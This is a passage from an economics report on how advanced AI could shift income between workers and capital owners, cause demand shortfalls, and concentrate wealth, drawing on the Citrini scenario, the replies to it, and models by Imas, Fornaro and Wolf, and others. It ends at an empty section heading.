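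In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, who receives almost all the income depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, the capital share eventually falls to zero and all income goes to workers, but if machines can do every task, the capital share rises to 100 percent. On the historical path, growth in these two cases is almost identical for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures alone which of them is coming.

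### When the bottleneck is something people own

If electricity, chips or building land limit output instead of labor, the extra income goes to the owners of those things. As an illustration, suppose payments for electricity make up 3 percent of national income, the elasticity of substitution between electricity and everything else is 0.3, and the supply of electricity is fixed. The table shows what happens as all other inputs, including AI workers, increase.

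| All other inputs | Total output | Share of income going to owners of electricity | Income of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1.0 | 3% | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 1.9 | 13% | 1.7 |
| 4 times | 3.2 | 44% | 1.8 |
| 8 times | 4.1 | 80% | 0.85 |

At first the bottleneck hardly matters, and nearly everyone shares in the boom. Later, the income of electricity owners grows by more than total output does. By the last row, output has quadrupled, but everyone else's combined income is 15 percent lower than at the start. If the other inputs grew 30 percent a year, the economy would reach that point in about eight years. "Everyone else" includes the owners of machines, so workers could lose much more than 15 percent.

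A fixed supply is an extreme assumption. High prices encourage companies to build power plants, and if electricity grew as fast as everything else, its share of income would stay at 3 percent. The outcome depends on how quickly supply responds, as with the capital supply elasticity. Firms can install chips quickly, but building new chip factories takes longer. Power plants and transmission lines also need permits, and Rinehart argues that explosive growth would require building data centers without permit delays.

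Issuing a permit takes almost no resources, but a shortage of permits benefits anyone who already has one. Existing power plants earn more while their competitors wait for approval, and landlords earn more when a city blocks new apartments. Governments could remove these bottlenecks faster than engineers could remove a physical one, but the people who profit from the scarcity have a reason to resist. Scarce land also limits wages, but permit restrictions can make housing scarce long before a country runs out of land.

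### What happens to the cost of living

AI will not cut all prices equally, so its effect on real income depends on what each household buys. Suppose a household spends half its budget on housing, care and utilities. If AI halves the price of everything else but these three become 50% more expensive, the household's cost of living doesn't change. Even if everything else became free, doubling the price of these three would cancel the gain. The average American household spends about a third of its budget on housing alone, and poorer households usually spend a larger share.

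US prices have diverged in this way for a long time. Between 2000 and 2022, average hourly pay and rents roughly doubled, and child care prices rose slightly more. Hospital and house prices roughly tripled. Televisions became more than 90 percent cheaper, partly because official statistics count a better picture as a price cut. Most of this happened before generative AI, so it shows which prices tend not to fall as technology improves, but it doesn't measure AI's effect on them.

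Rising care prices and rising house prices have different causes and different effects on workers. Child care became more expensive roughly in step with pay, as the cost disease predicts. A typical worker needs to work about as many hours to pay for it as in 2000, and much of the higher price goes to other workers. This alone can't make workers as a group poorer, although it can hurt a family whose pay has stopped rising. When house prices triple because cities allow too little building, the gain goes to people who already own homes, and first-time buyers need to work many more hours to afford one.

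Electricity could follow either pattern. US household electricity prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2024, slightly more than prices overall. Data centers were one of several causes, along with fuel costs and spending on the grid. If AI companies' demand for power grows faster than utilities can add supply, households will pay more for electricity even if they never use AI. A worker with flat pay could then afford more software but less heating, and a price index that gave both their usual weights might show no loss of purchasing power.

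## Checking whether spending and saving can keep up with output

Most of the models described so far calculate what an economy could produce and assume that someone will buy it. If wages shrink toward nothing, the buyers would have to be owners of capital, governments, foreign customers or firms investing in more machines, instead of workers. If together they buy less than the economy can produce, there is a demand shortfall, in which firms leave machines idle and output stays below its potential even though the technology works. A forecaster who expects both explosive growth and vanishing wages therefore has to explain who buys the output.

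### The Citrini scenario

This worry reached Wall Street in February 2026 through Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. James van Geelen, founder of the investment research firm, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah wrote the essay as a memo dated June 2028. They called it a scenario, not a prediction.

In the scenario, AI works as well as its developers hoped. Companies lay off office staff, increase their profits, and spend part of the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. The people who lose their jobs cut their spending, and many take lower-paid work, which pushes down pay in those jobs too. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and automate to protect their profits, which starts another round of layoffs. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 percent, the S&P 500 index of US shares is 38 percent below its peak, and the labor share has fallen from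 56 to 46 percent in four years.

In Citrini Research's scenario, productivity and GDP at first grow quickly while wages shrink. Citrini calls the extra output "Ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts but the income from it doesn't go to people who would spend it. By mid-2027, GDP is falling too.

Spending drops sharply because well-paid people do so much of it. Citrini Research says the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, and estimates that losing 2 percent of white-collar jobs would cut discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. These households live on their savings for two or three quarters, which delays the damage. Then they struggle to pay their mortgages, and software companies default on their loans because customers have replaced their products with AI.

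In an ordinary recession, firms invest less when sales fall, which would slow automation. Citrini Research argues that automation would not slow in this case because firms pay for AI out of the wages they save. In its example, a company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen.

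To estimate how much total spending falls in this example, suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn and shareholders spend 20 cents. The $30 million in lost wages then cuts workers' spending by $27 million. If the AI suppliers spend their extra $15 million on chips, electricity and buildings, and shareholders receive the other $15 million and spend $3 million of it, total spending falls by $9 million. If competition instead forces the company to pass the shareholders' $15 million on to customers through lower prices, and customers spend 60 cents of each dollar they save, total spending falls by only $3 million. The fall in spending depends on where the savings go as much as on the number of layoffs.

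The essay came out on a Sunday, and on Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.04 percent and the Dow Jones index fell about 800 points. IBM's shares fell 13 percent, but Brady (2026), in *The viral ‘Ghost GDP’ essay predicting a devastating AI doom loop*, connects that fall to Anthropic's announcement that its coding tool could modernize the old software that runs on IBM computers. New US tariffs were also unsettling investors that week, so nobody can say how much of the decline the essay caused. Bloch (2026) replied with *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, a memo with the same fictional date in which AI is just as abundant but unemployment is 3.1 percent.

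### The replies from Citadel Securities and Krugman

Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), a reply by the trading firm's strategist Frank Flight, relies mainly on national accounting. Output always equals the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports. If output rises, at least one of these must rise, so GDP can't boom while total spending collapses.

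This is a good objection to Ghost GDP if the term means output that nobody buys. It doesn't rule out the later part of the Citrini scenario, in which GDP falls, because the accounts balance in a depression too. They would also balance in a boom where households buy less and firms invest much more.

Flight accepts that people spend less out of profits than out of wages, but notes that they do spend some and that firms and governments use the rest. He argues that a lasting slump would require AI to spread much faster and replace nearly all labor, investment to absorb almost none of the savings, governments to do nothing, and computing power to grow without limit. He doubts the last condition most, because firms trying to replace office workers quickly would bid up the price of computing until some workers were cheaper than AI. Flight (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, added in April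 that computing needs rise with the square of a task's complexity. A shortage of computing would protect jobs but also hold back explosive growth.

Flight also cited current data showing that job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent from a year earlier and that the share of people using AI daily at work was stable. These figures cover early 2026, so they are weak evidence about a crisis that Citrini Research placed in 2027.

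In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman agreed that AI might wipe out whole industries but denied that this would reduce total spending. If AI makes some goods cheaper, their buyers have money left over to spend on other things. He couldn't think of a case in which technology disrupting an industry had caused a general economic crisis. The US tech boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended.

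Krugman allowed one exception. If the people and firms that lose out are deep in debt, they may have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He saw no evidence of this, but it's the part of the Citrini scenario that deserves the most attention, because it involves a $13 trillion mortgage market and $2.5 trillion of private loans to companies. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, uses a formula to estimate the chance that a borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments will default within a year. It is about 2 percent at first, 18 percent after a permanent 20 percent pay cut, and 40 percent after a 30 percent cut.

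Those numbers are based on assumed values, not loan records. Chen adds that a national crisis would also require the losses to be permanent, hit many borrowers at once, and leave them unable to renegotiate their loans. House prices fell 40 percent in Detroit when the car industry shrank and 30 percent in Houston after the 1980s energy bust, but neither collapse by itself brought down the national economy.

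Critics also offered a milder reading of the scenario. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a comparison with the "Engels' pause" in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when wages stagnated but output per person kept growing.

The labor share falls in both kinds of forecast, by 10 points in the Citrini scenario and by almost 15 points in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where GDP ends 32 percent above the no-AI path. The two scenarios differ in what happens to the income that no longer goes to workers.

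### A model in which demand collapses

Krugman's argument works if the people who gain from AI increase their spending by about as much as the people who lose cut theirs. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas worked out what happens if they don't. He begins with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most 10 of each a day. When self-operating nets replace the fishers, the fishers move to harvesting coconuts, and fish gets cheaper for everyone. When machines take over the coconuts too, the workers have no income. The owners together still eat 200 items a day, though the machines could supply 10,000.

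Imas turns the story into a model using the marginal propensity to consume, which is the part of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. Workers spend 90 cents and owners 20 cents. Households also buy a baseline amount, b, that doesn't depend on their income. With a labor share of s, the average propensity to consume is

m = 0.90 × s + 0.20 × (1 − s)

Nobody invests in the simplest version, so output equals consumption:

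Y = b + m × Y, which gives Y = b ÷ (1 − m)

Before AI, the labor share is 0.60 and baseline consumption is 38. The average propensity is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62, and output is 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100. AI then cuts the labor share to 0.05 and lowers prices by 30 percent. Because people already have most of what they want, baseline consumption rises only to 40. The average propensity falls to 0.045 + 0.19 = 0.235, and output falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52.

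Workers' income drops from 60 to less than 3, while owners' income rises from 40 to about 50. The owners try to save most of their income, but no one borrows the money to build anything, so firms lose that amount in sales. Firms cut production until households as a group save nothing.

#### How far the labor share has to fall

Imas thinks output is unlikely to shrink, partly because the labor share would have to collapse first. His formula supports this only if lower prices make people buy much more. The table shows the labor share below which output falls, given his figures for what workers and owners spend.

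| Rise in baseline consumption | Output falls if the labor share drops below |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 5% (Imas's example) | 57% |
| 43% (in proportion to a 30% price cut) | 37% |
| 100% | 6% |
| More than 110% | Output never falls |

In Imas's own example, a three-point drop in the labor share is enough to shrink the economy, which makes the simple model hard to believe as it stands. By Citrini Research's figures, the US labor share fell from 64 to 56 percent between 1974 and 2024. Under Imas's formula, with baseline consumption unchanged, this alone would have cut output by about 14 percent. The country had no lasting slump of that size because other spending filled the gap.

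#### What the collapse depends on

Most of the output loss in the island model comes from assuming that savings never become investment, rather than from people having enough of everything. Even if people bought more in full proportion to the 30 percent price cut, baseline consumption would rise to about 54, and output would still fall to 71.

Imas doubts that owners would run out of things to buy anyway. Artificial light became about 40,000 times cheaper between 1800 and the 1990s. People did not use 40,000 times as much of it, but they found new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. Flight makes the same point with John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that people would work only fifteen hours a week by now. Keynes was roughly right about productivity, but people chose to consume more instead.

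The model also has no government. Imas expects political pressure to bring more social insurance or shorter working weeks before GDP starts to shrink, and he favors a national fund that would give every citizen a share of capital income.

*The recessionary pressures of generative AI* (2024) makes a similar argument with a threshold. A small rise in AI capital relative to labor makes workers more productive, lowers prices and increases demand, while a large one displaces so many workers that demand falls. "Productivity overhang" is the paper's term for the potential output that nobody can afford to buy. The threshold comes from a stylized graph, and the paper doesn't estimate where it lies.

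### Investment and interest rates

In a second version of the model, Imas lets firms invest. Investment is 15 percent of output before AI, but afterward firms would have to invest more than half of output to keep the economy at 100. He considers that unrealistic unless profitable projects become much more plentiful, and calculates that output drops to about 37.

His result follows if baseline consumption stays at 23 and firms keep investing 15 percent of their sales, since 23 ÷ (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) is about 37. Investment then falls with sales, which makes the slump deeper than in the first version.

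Central banks normally respond to weak spending by cutting interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper and saving less attractive. The collapse Imas describes requires a floor under interest rates. Such a floor exists because people can hold cash instead of accepting a rate far below zero. If rates can't fall low enough for firms to want to borrow all the savings, output falls until people save less.

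#### The same automation with two interest rate policies

Fornaro and Wolf (2026) test whether spending and saving can keep up with output in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. In their model, workers spend everything they earn. The richest tenth own the capital and enjoy being wealthy, so they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Automation raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent and increases what the economy can produce by 10 percent in the long run.

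If the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was, output falls. Fornaro and Wolf show that total capital income then stays the same. Its share of output has risen from 40 to 43 percent, so output must shrink to 40/43 of its old level, a loss of 7 percent. Workers bear the whole loss, and their income falls by about 12 percent. Firms invest no more than before, because weak sales cancel the extra incentive that automation gives them to buy machines.

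If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, output eventually rises by 10 percent. Workers' share of output falls from 60 to 57 percent, but their income ends up 4 or 5 percent higher because output has grown. Their income falls at first, because the labor share drops before firms have built the machines that raise output.

Early on, automation reduces firms' need for workers, so real wages have to fall for everyone to find work. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so real wages fall through rising prices instead. The central bank may face fast productivity growth, inflation and a weak job market at the same time. If it doesn't allow the inflation, unemployment rises.

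The central bank may later run out of room to cut interest rates. The investment boom raises the interest rate needed for full employment, but after the boom, weak consumption pulls that rate below its starting point. In a version of the model where the safe interest rate starts at about 0.5 percent, it falls to zero and the economy stays below its potential for years. Fornaro and Wolf also cite research showing that the US labor share and the interest rate needed for full employment have tended to move together. Falling rates may therefore have helped the US avoid a slump as the labor share declined, which would leave less room to cut rates next time.

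Fornaro and Wolf don't claim that a slump is the most likely outcome, and their example is small. They say AI might increase spending if it raised long-run growth, because people expecting a richer future would invest and consume more.

#### Who buys the output in an explosive economy

An economy can buy an enormous amount of its own output if it keeps building machines. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, households invest 56 percent of output because machines are so profitable. Imas calls about that rate of investment unrealistic. With the same machines, growth of 30 percent a year would require investing 80 percent of output. Firms buying machines would be the main customers, but consumption could still grow 30 percent a year.

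Interest rates would also be far above any floor, because capital in that economy earns 40 percent a year. Imas's trap arises only when profitable investments are scarce, and explosive growth requires plenty of them. Pessimistic firms could in principle stop an economy from making the transition to explosive growth, because firms invest only if they expect customers.

The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues is closer to the second world. In 2030, owners of capital earn about $11 trillion more than they would without AI. If they saved four-fifths of that extra income, as Imas assumes, they would add about $9 trillion a year to savings. But the scenario requires about $66 trillion of extra capital in less than four years, or more than $16 trillion a year. While that investment continued, the economy would be short of savings, and weak demand would be a danger only if the investment stopped.

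### Whether layoffs can feed on themselves

Citrini Research says its loop has no natural brake. Chen wrote a formal version of it to find out when that would be true. In the model, the labor share falls as AI takes over tasks, rises as people find new tasks, and falls further when disappointing sales lead firms to automate faster. If new tasks appear quickly enough, the labor share doesn't fall. If they appear more slowly, it settles at a lower level, and if AI improves fast enough, it falls toward zero.

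In the model, disappointing sales are the gap between the sales firms expected and the sales they made. If firms forecast weak demand correctly, the gap is zero and this part of the loop disappears. The spiral therefore depends on firms repeatedly overestimating their sales. Chen's proof that the spiral can become explosive is also unconvincing. Its stability condition, as written, is easier to meet when displacement is faster, but he concludes the opposite.

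Chen assumes that workers spend 85 cents of each dollar they earn and owners spend 15 cents. His formula requires the two amounts to add up to a dollar. He says the evidence suggests owners spend closer to 30 or 40 cents, so this restriction makes the test more severe. If the labor share fell from 56 to 46 percent, as in the Citrini scenario, consumption would fall from 54 to 47 percent of output under his assumptions. If owners spent 35 cents, it would fall from 63 to 58 percent.

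He ran the model 2,000 times, varying all the inputs. In the typical run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers. In about 14 percent of runs, demand fell short by more than 30 percent. That figure is the share of input combinations he tried, not the probability of a crisis. In a separate simulation of rapid AI progress, consumption fell 5 to 12 percent over ten years, compared with 5 percent in the recession of 2007 to 2009.

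Chen defines Ghost GDP as output growth minus growth in total pay. It can therefore be large in a boom, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where output soars and total pay hardly changes. The measure shows who is gaining, but it can't show by itself whether spending is too low.

He also argues that Ghost GDP slows the velocity of money, which is GDP divided by the amount of money in the economy. US velocity has fallen 36 percent since 1997. But his formula gives a fall of less than 15 percent even for the entire decline in the labor share since 1960, so most of the drop must have other causes. For example, people usually hold more money when interest rates are low, which reduces velocity.

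### A fall in output with no lack of buyers

Better machines can reduce output even if everything produced is sold. Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, models an economy in which one firm is the only employer and the only seller. The capital stock is fixed, and people won't work if the wage falls below a minimum.

With Barkan's numbers, the firm first makes about 100 units of output, pays workers about 45 and keeps about 55 before paying for its capital. Once machines alone can make about 60 units, the firm dismisses everyone and keeps all 60. Profit rises, but output falls by about 40 percent. Output passes its old level once the machines are about two-thirds more productive than they were when the firm switched to them.

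Barkan's equations give a fall in output of about 45 percent even when many firms compete for the same workers and capital, though he treats the lack of competition as the key assumption. Output drops because the new machines draw capital away from workers and because people quit when their pay falls by about a tenth. Neither effect would last long in an economy that could build more capital and where people needed the work. Barkan says the model is too simple to fit to real data and offers it as a counterexample to the belief that higher productivity must raise output. Korinek and colleagues' results also depend heavily on the supply of capital, but in them GDP rises even when capital is scarce, partly because workers keep working when pay falls.

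### When people save too little

In *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell and colleagues, output is lower because of the opposite problem to the one in Imas's model. According to Imas's summary, some workers write computer code, and others perform personal services that machines can't. People live for two periods of 30 to 40 years each, working and saving in the first and living on their savings in the second. The savings of the young pay for the economy's machines and buildings.

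Then technology improves so that code lasts longer. Programmers do well at first because their code keeps its value, and wages, savings and output all rise. But old code accumulates and reduces demand for new code. For example, once a chess program can beat every human, there is little reason to pay for a better one. Programmers move into services and push down pay there. The young then earn and save less, so the next generation has less capital to work with, which lowers wages again.

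In one simulation, people have a saving rate of 0.2 and the fraction of old code that stays usable rises from zero to 0.7. National income first rises 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point. The stock of physical capital falls by 65 percent, wages by 25 percent and the well-being of later generations by 16.5 percent. With a saving rate of 0.85, the same change in technology leaves people permanently better off.

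The return on capital rises as capital gets scarce, which would normally encourage saving. In this model higher returns don't help, because the young can save only from their wages. If people lived much longer or left money to their children, higher returns would lead them to save more, which would correct the shortage. Imas adds that pension funds, national investment funds and governments would have decades to react.

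In *Robots Are Us*, the people who own capital are retired and spend everything they have, while in Imas's model they spend 20 cents of each extra dollar. Fornaro and Wolf note that the richest tenth own most US capital, and cite evidence that the very rich save a larger share of their income as it grows. Such saving makes the slow loss of capital less likely in the United States, but weak demand a more serious risk.

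### Lower output or only slower growth

The table sets out the conditions that lead to each result.

| Case | What has to be true | What happens to output |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting demand shortfall | Owners stop wanting more, firms don't invest the savings, interest rates can't fall enough, and governments don't act | Falls and stays low |
| Temporary demand shortfall | Layoffs cut spending before interest rates, investment or governments respond | Falls or grows slowly for a few years, then catches up |
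| Too little saving | Owners spend most of their income, and investment depends on wages | Rises, then sinks below its starting point over decades |
| Fixed capital | Machines take capital from workers, and people quit when pay slips | Falls, then recovers as machines improve |
| Enough saving and investment | Owners save a lot, and firms borrow and invest it | Keeps growing, explosively if machines can do nearly everything |

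A spending shortfall that stays a constant share of potential output can only delay growth. Suppose spending settles 7 percent below what the economy can produce, the same percentage by which output fell from its starting point in Fornaro and Wolf's slump. If potential output grows 2 percent a year, that shortfall equals more than three and a half years of growth. If it grows 30 percent a year, the shortfall equals about three months of growth. To stop the faster-growing economy from growing, the shortfall would have to widen by roughly a quarter of potential output every year. That could happen only if owners capped all their purchases, including new machines.

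Weak demand is therefore the greater danger when AI replaces many workers but raises productivity only a little, because there is then little growth to offset the loss. A short recession of this kind is quite plausible if layoffs come quickly and central banks respond late. The long slump would require several unlikely conditions to persist at the same time, and Imas, who built the model, thinks it probably won't happen. He still expects weak spending to pull growth toward the lower end of current forecasts.

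GDP can also keep growing while many people lose their income. If owners invest most of what workers used to earn, that investment creates demand for machines and output rises, but households that lived on wages are still poorer unless they have another source of income. Imas warns against using GDP figures to judge the effects on people's welfare.

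## Turning national income into household income

A falling labor share makes a household poorer only if the household loses more in pay than it gains from owning capital. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, total pay hardly changes while output rises by about a third. If every household owned an equal share of the capital, the average household would be about a third richer. Actual ownership is very unequal, so many households can lose income during rapid growth.

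Before taxes and government payments, a household's income is roughly

household income = pay + rate of return × wealth

Forecasters often estimate pay and sometimes estimate returns. They rarely ask who has the wealth.

### Who owns capital in the United States

The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes quarterly estimates of household wealth for five groups, from the poorest half to the richest 0.1 percent. In the third quarter of 2025, the richest 1 percent owned 31.7 percent of household wealth, the highest share since records began in 1989, according to CBS News. The poorest 90 percent owned about as much. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent increase mainly to three years of strong stock market gains.

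By early 2026 the richest 1 percent of households had a net worth of $55.0 trillion (Federal Reserve, *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*, 2026). The richest 0.1 percent held $25.1 trillion of that (Federal Reserve, *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026).

The gap is wider for the assets most likely to gain from AI. The poorest half of households own 1.1 percent of company shares and mutual funds (Federal Reserve, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, 2026). Their financial assets, including bank deposits and pensions, total $3.4 trillion (Federal Reserve, *Financial Assets Held by the Bottom 50%*, 2026). Households between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of wealth have $25.8 trillion (Federal Reserve, *Financial Assets Held by the 99th to 99.9th Wealth Percentiles*, 2026), about 420 times as much per household.

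According to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026), the average household in every fifth of the income distribution gets most of its income from work. The top 1 percent get a much larger share of their income from capital, and their incomes rise and fall with the stock market. Their share of all income, before taxes and means-tested benefits, doubled from 9 percent in 1979 to 18 percent in 2022, while the poorest fifth's share slipped from 5 to 4 percent.

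Public health insurance for people on low incomes gives the poorest fifth some protection against falling pay. In 2022 it was worth 48 percent of that group's other income, up from 9 percent in 1979. For the top two fifths, all benefits for people on low incomes have generally totaled less than 2 percent of income. Many of the office workers in the extreme scenario would therefore start with almost no such support and would qualify only after losing most of their income and savings.

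#### Pensions and homes

Retirement accounts spread capital more widely than other investments do. In a defined-contribution plan, such as a 401(k), workers invest part of their pay and own the balance. The richest 1 percent have about 12 percent of the money in these plans. That figure is the sum of two Fed series, *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* (2026) for the 99th to 99.9th percentiles and the matching one for the top 0.1 percent. People with these accounts gain when profits rise, but people with traditional pensions usually don't, because their payments depend on past salary.

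Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and that about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Home ownership is more widespread. About 66 percent of families owned their home in 2022, according to the ABA Banking Journal, and real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. But the return on owning a house is mainly the rent saved, and automation does little to raise it. Trammell and Patel point out that an ordinary house in Kansas City isn't used to make chips, robots or energy, and that the very rich won't want to buy it. The land under most houses isn't worth much either, since the price of a median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A paid-off house protects its owner against rising rents, but it can't replace a salary.

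Young people also tend to have less wealth because they have had less time to save. Between the 2022 and 2025 rounds of the Fed's survey of family finances, median net worth rose 37 percent for families headed by someone aged 75 or older and fell 23 percent for the youngest families, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Families 75 and Older See Median Net Worth Rise 37%* (2026). If AI mostly eliminates entry-level jobs, as Amodei expects, the losses will fall on those with the least capital to make up for them.

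### How much capital a household needs to break even

Korinek and colleagues don't calculate household incomes, but their figures for 2030 allow a rough estimate. The arithmetic here is an illustration and not one of their results. In the extreme scenario, the cognitive wage ends up 11.5 percent below the no-AI path, while owners of capital earn a net return of 8.3 percent a year instead of 6.5 percent, or about 28 percent more. Suppose a household would have received a fraction c of its income from capital without AI, and that it owns the same capital in both cases. It breaks even when

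c × 27.7 = (1 − c) × 11.5

which gives c = 0.29. A household in which the only earner loses their job has to replace the whole salary, so 11.5 becomes 100 and c rises to 0.78.

| Share of income from capital without AI | Wealth alongside an $80,000 salary | Income if pay falls 11.5% | Income if the job goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | −11.5% | −100% |
| 10% | $137,000 | −7.6% | −87% |
| 29% | $510,000 | No change | −63% |
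| 50% | $1.2 million | +8% | −36% |
| 78% | $4.4 million | +19% | No change |

The table leaves out unemployment benefits and taxes, and assumes every household earns the average return. It also measures losses against the no-AI path. Compared with mid-2026, the cognitive wage falls only about 6 percent, so a household that keeps its job needs about 18 percent of its income from capital to avoid becoming poorer than it was then.

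Few households that rely on a salary have half a million dollars invested. The financial assets of the poorest half average about $50,000 per household, before subtracting debts. An extra 1.8 percentage points of return on that amount is $900 a year, a tenth of what the worker with the $80,000 salary loses even if they keep their job.

#### Why the rise in total capital income misleads

Total capital income rises 81 percent in the extreme scenario, but most of that rise comes from a capital stock 56 percent larger than it would have been. A household gets income from the extra machines only if it buys some of them. Using 81 percent in the formula would therefore put the break-even point much too low, at about 12 percent of income.

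In the earlier example, a machine worth $100 rents for $11.50 a year without AI, and $5 of that covers wear. In the extreme scenario it rents for $13.30. The rent per machine rises 16 percent and the capital stock grows 56 percent, so total rent rises about 81 percent (1.16 × 1.56 ≈ 1.81). Someone who already owned the machine earns $8.30 after wear instead of $6.50, which is the 28 percent increase in the table. People who buy the additional machines also earn income from them, but they have to spend less on other things or borrow to buy them.

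#### Faster growth makes a small stake worth more

With a return of 8.3 percent, a household needs about $960,000 to earn $80,000 a year from capital. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, where capital earns 40 percent, the household would need $200,000. Even the $50,000 that the poorest half own on average would bring in $20,000 a year. Explosive growth therefore makes impoverishment less likely for people who own a little, but not for the quarter of Americans who own nothing.

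That calculation is generous because a savings account or a house wouldn't earn 40 percent. Trammell and Patel add that share prices may fall even as dividends rise, because investors discount future income more heavily when interest rates are high. A family that had to sell its shares soon after losing a job could get a low price for them.

### Workers who build AI and workers who compete with it

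A household without capital can become poorer even when the labor share doesn't fall. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which AI is itself a product of human labor. They divide workers into three groups:

- Some workers build AI and also use it elsewhere, such as machine learning engineers and software architects.
- Others work alongside AI but neither build it nor compete with it, such as doctors, teachers and managers.
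- The rest do work that AI can replace, such as customer service, routine coding and translation.

As AI improves, the builders' pay grows faster than GDP because other employers have to compete with AI companies for them. The second group's pay grows in line with GDP. Workers in the third group can't charge more than AI costs for the same work, so their pay falls in absolute terms even though total output rises. Some workers end up poorer even though all income goes to workers in the competitive version of the model, which has no capital or profits.

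While AI is displacing workers, the pay gap between the people who build AI and the workers who compete with it depends only on how productive AI is. AI must cost the same as the workers it competes with, and its cost depends on what builders and those workers earn. If builders account for half the cost of making AI, the equations imply that doubling AI's productivity quadruples their pay relative to those workers' pay. The number of people in each group doesn't affect this ratio, so retraining would help the people who became builders but wouldn't narrow the gap for those still competing with AI.

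The equations also imply that the losses eventually stop. Once AI has taken over all the competing workers' old jobs, those workers still help produce AI, and their pay then rises with GDP from its lower level. This recovery depends on AI never being able to build AI without them. Davidson and colleagues' argument for explosive growth assumes the opposite, that AI does a growing share of AI research.

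Jackson and Kanik also consider a single company that controls AI. It charges more than competing suppliers would, so AI spreads more slowly and workers who compete with AI lose less. Output is lower, and part of the income goes to the company's owners.

### Does the return on capital stay high?

Owners' gains could be temporary. In the standard theory, people will save any amount as long as the return compensates them for waiting. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, puts this required return at 3 to 5 percent a year after depreciation. If AI pushes the return higher, people save more and build more machines until it falls back. Owners then earn their usual return, and workers get the productivity gain, as in Caselli and Manning's theorem.

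Moll, Rachel and Restrepo argue that automation can permanently raise the return on wealth. In their model, family fortunes don't last forever, so people as a group hold more wealth only if the return stays higher. Automation increases the demand for capital, and the return must rise to encourage the extra saving. People who are already wealthy save much of the additional income and pull further ahead. Wages can stagnate, so families who live on them gain little from a growing economy.

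In their long-run schedule, a one-percentage-point rise in the return increases the capital stock by about 50 percent. Korinek and colleagues use half that response in their baseline. The table shows how the extreme scenario changes with the supply of capital. The last column, again an illustration, gives the share of income from capital that a household on the average wage would need to break even.

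| Supply of capital | Net return | Average wage | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce (elasticity 1) | 10.3% | −9.2% | 14% |
| Baseline (elasticity 3) | 8.3% | +9.7% | None |
| Moll, Rachel and Restrepo's value (about 6) | 7.5% | +18.3% | None |
| Unlimited | 6.5% | +30.1% | None |

When capital is scarce, workers lose more but its owners gain more, so even a modest stake in it compensates someone on the average wage. Owning some capital therefore insures workers against the outcome that harms them most.

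### Could a few families end up owning almost everything?

Trammell and Patel, an economist and a podcast host, start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past because accumulating capital lowers returns and raises wages, which limits inequality. When there are more hammers than hands to use them, each hammer becomes less valuable and each pair of hands more valuable. Full automation removes this limit because machines no longer need people to operate them.

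Trammell and Patel then ask what happens to income inequality when all income comes from capital. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. It could rise further because company shares have a Gini coefficient above 0.9, and poorer people hold most of their wealth in other kinds of asset. Trammell and Patel use 0.95 as an example of where income inequality might settle. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

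Inequality would keep growing from there if the rich continued to save a larger share of their income. Suppose one family saves 80 percent of its investment income and another saves 50 percent. With a 5 percent return, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's doubles in about 48 years. If explosive growth raised the return to 40 percent, the ratio would double in about seven years.

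The rich may also earn higher returns. A sovereign wealth fund can buy shares in a private AI company more easily than a retirement saver can. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise partly to technology that is hard for outsiders to value, which makes small investors reluctant to pay as much as large ones. AI might narrow the gap in returns by making such companies easier to value.

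Young people would also lose their usual way of catching up, saving from their wages. Their wealth would depend on how much their parents passed on to them, and a family that spent its fortune could probably never earn it back.

#### What the critics dispute

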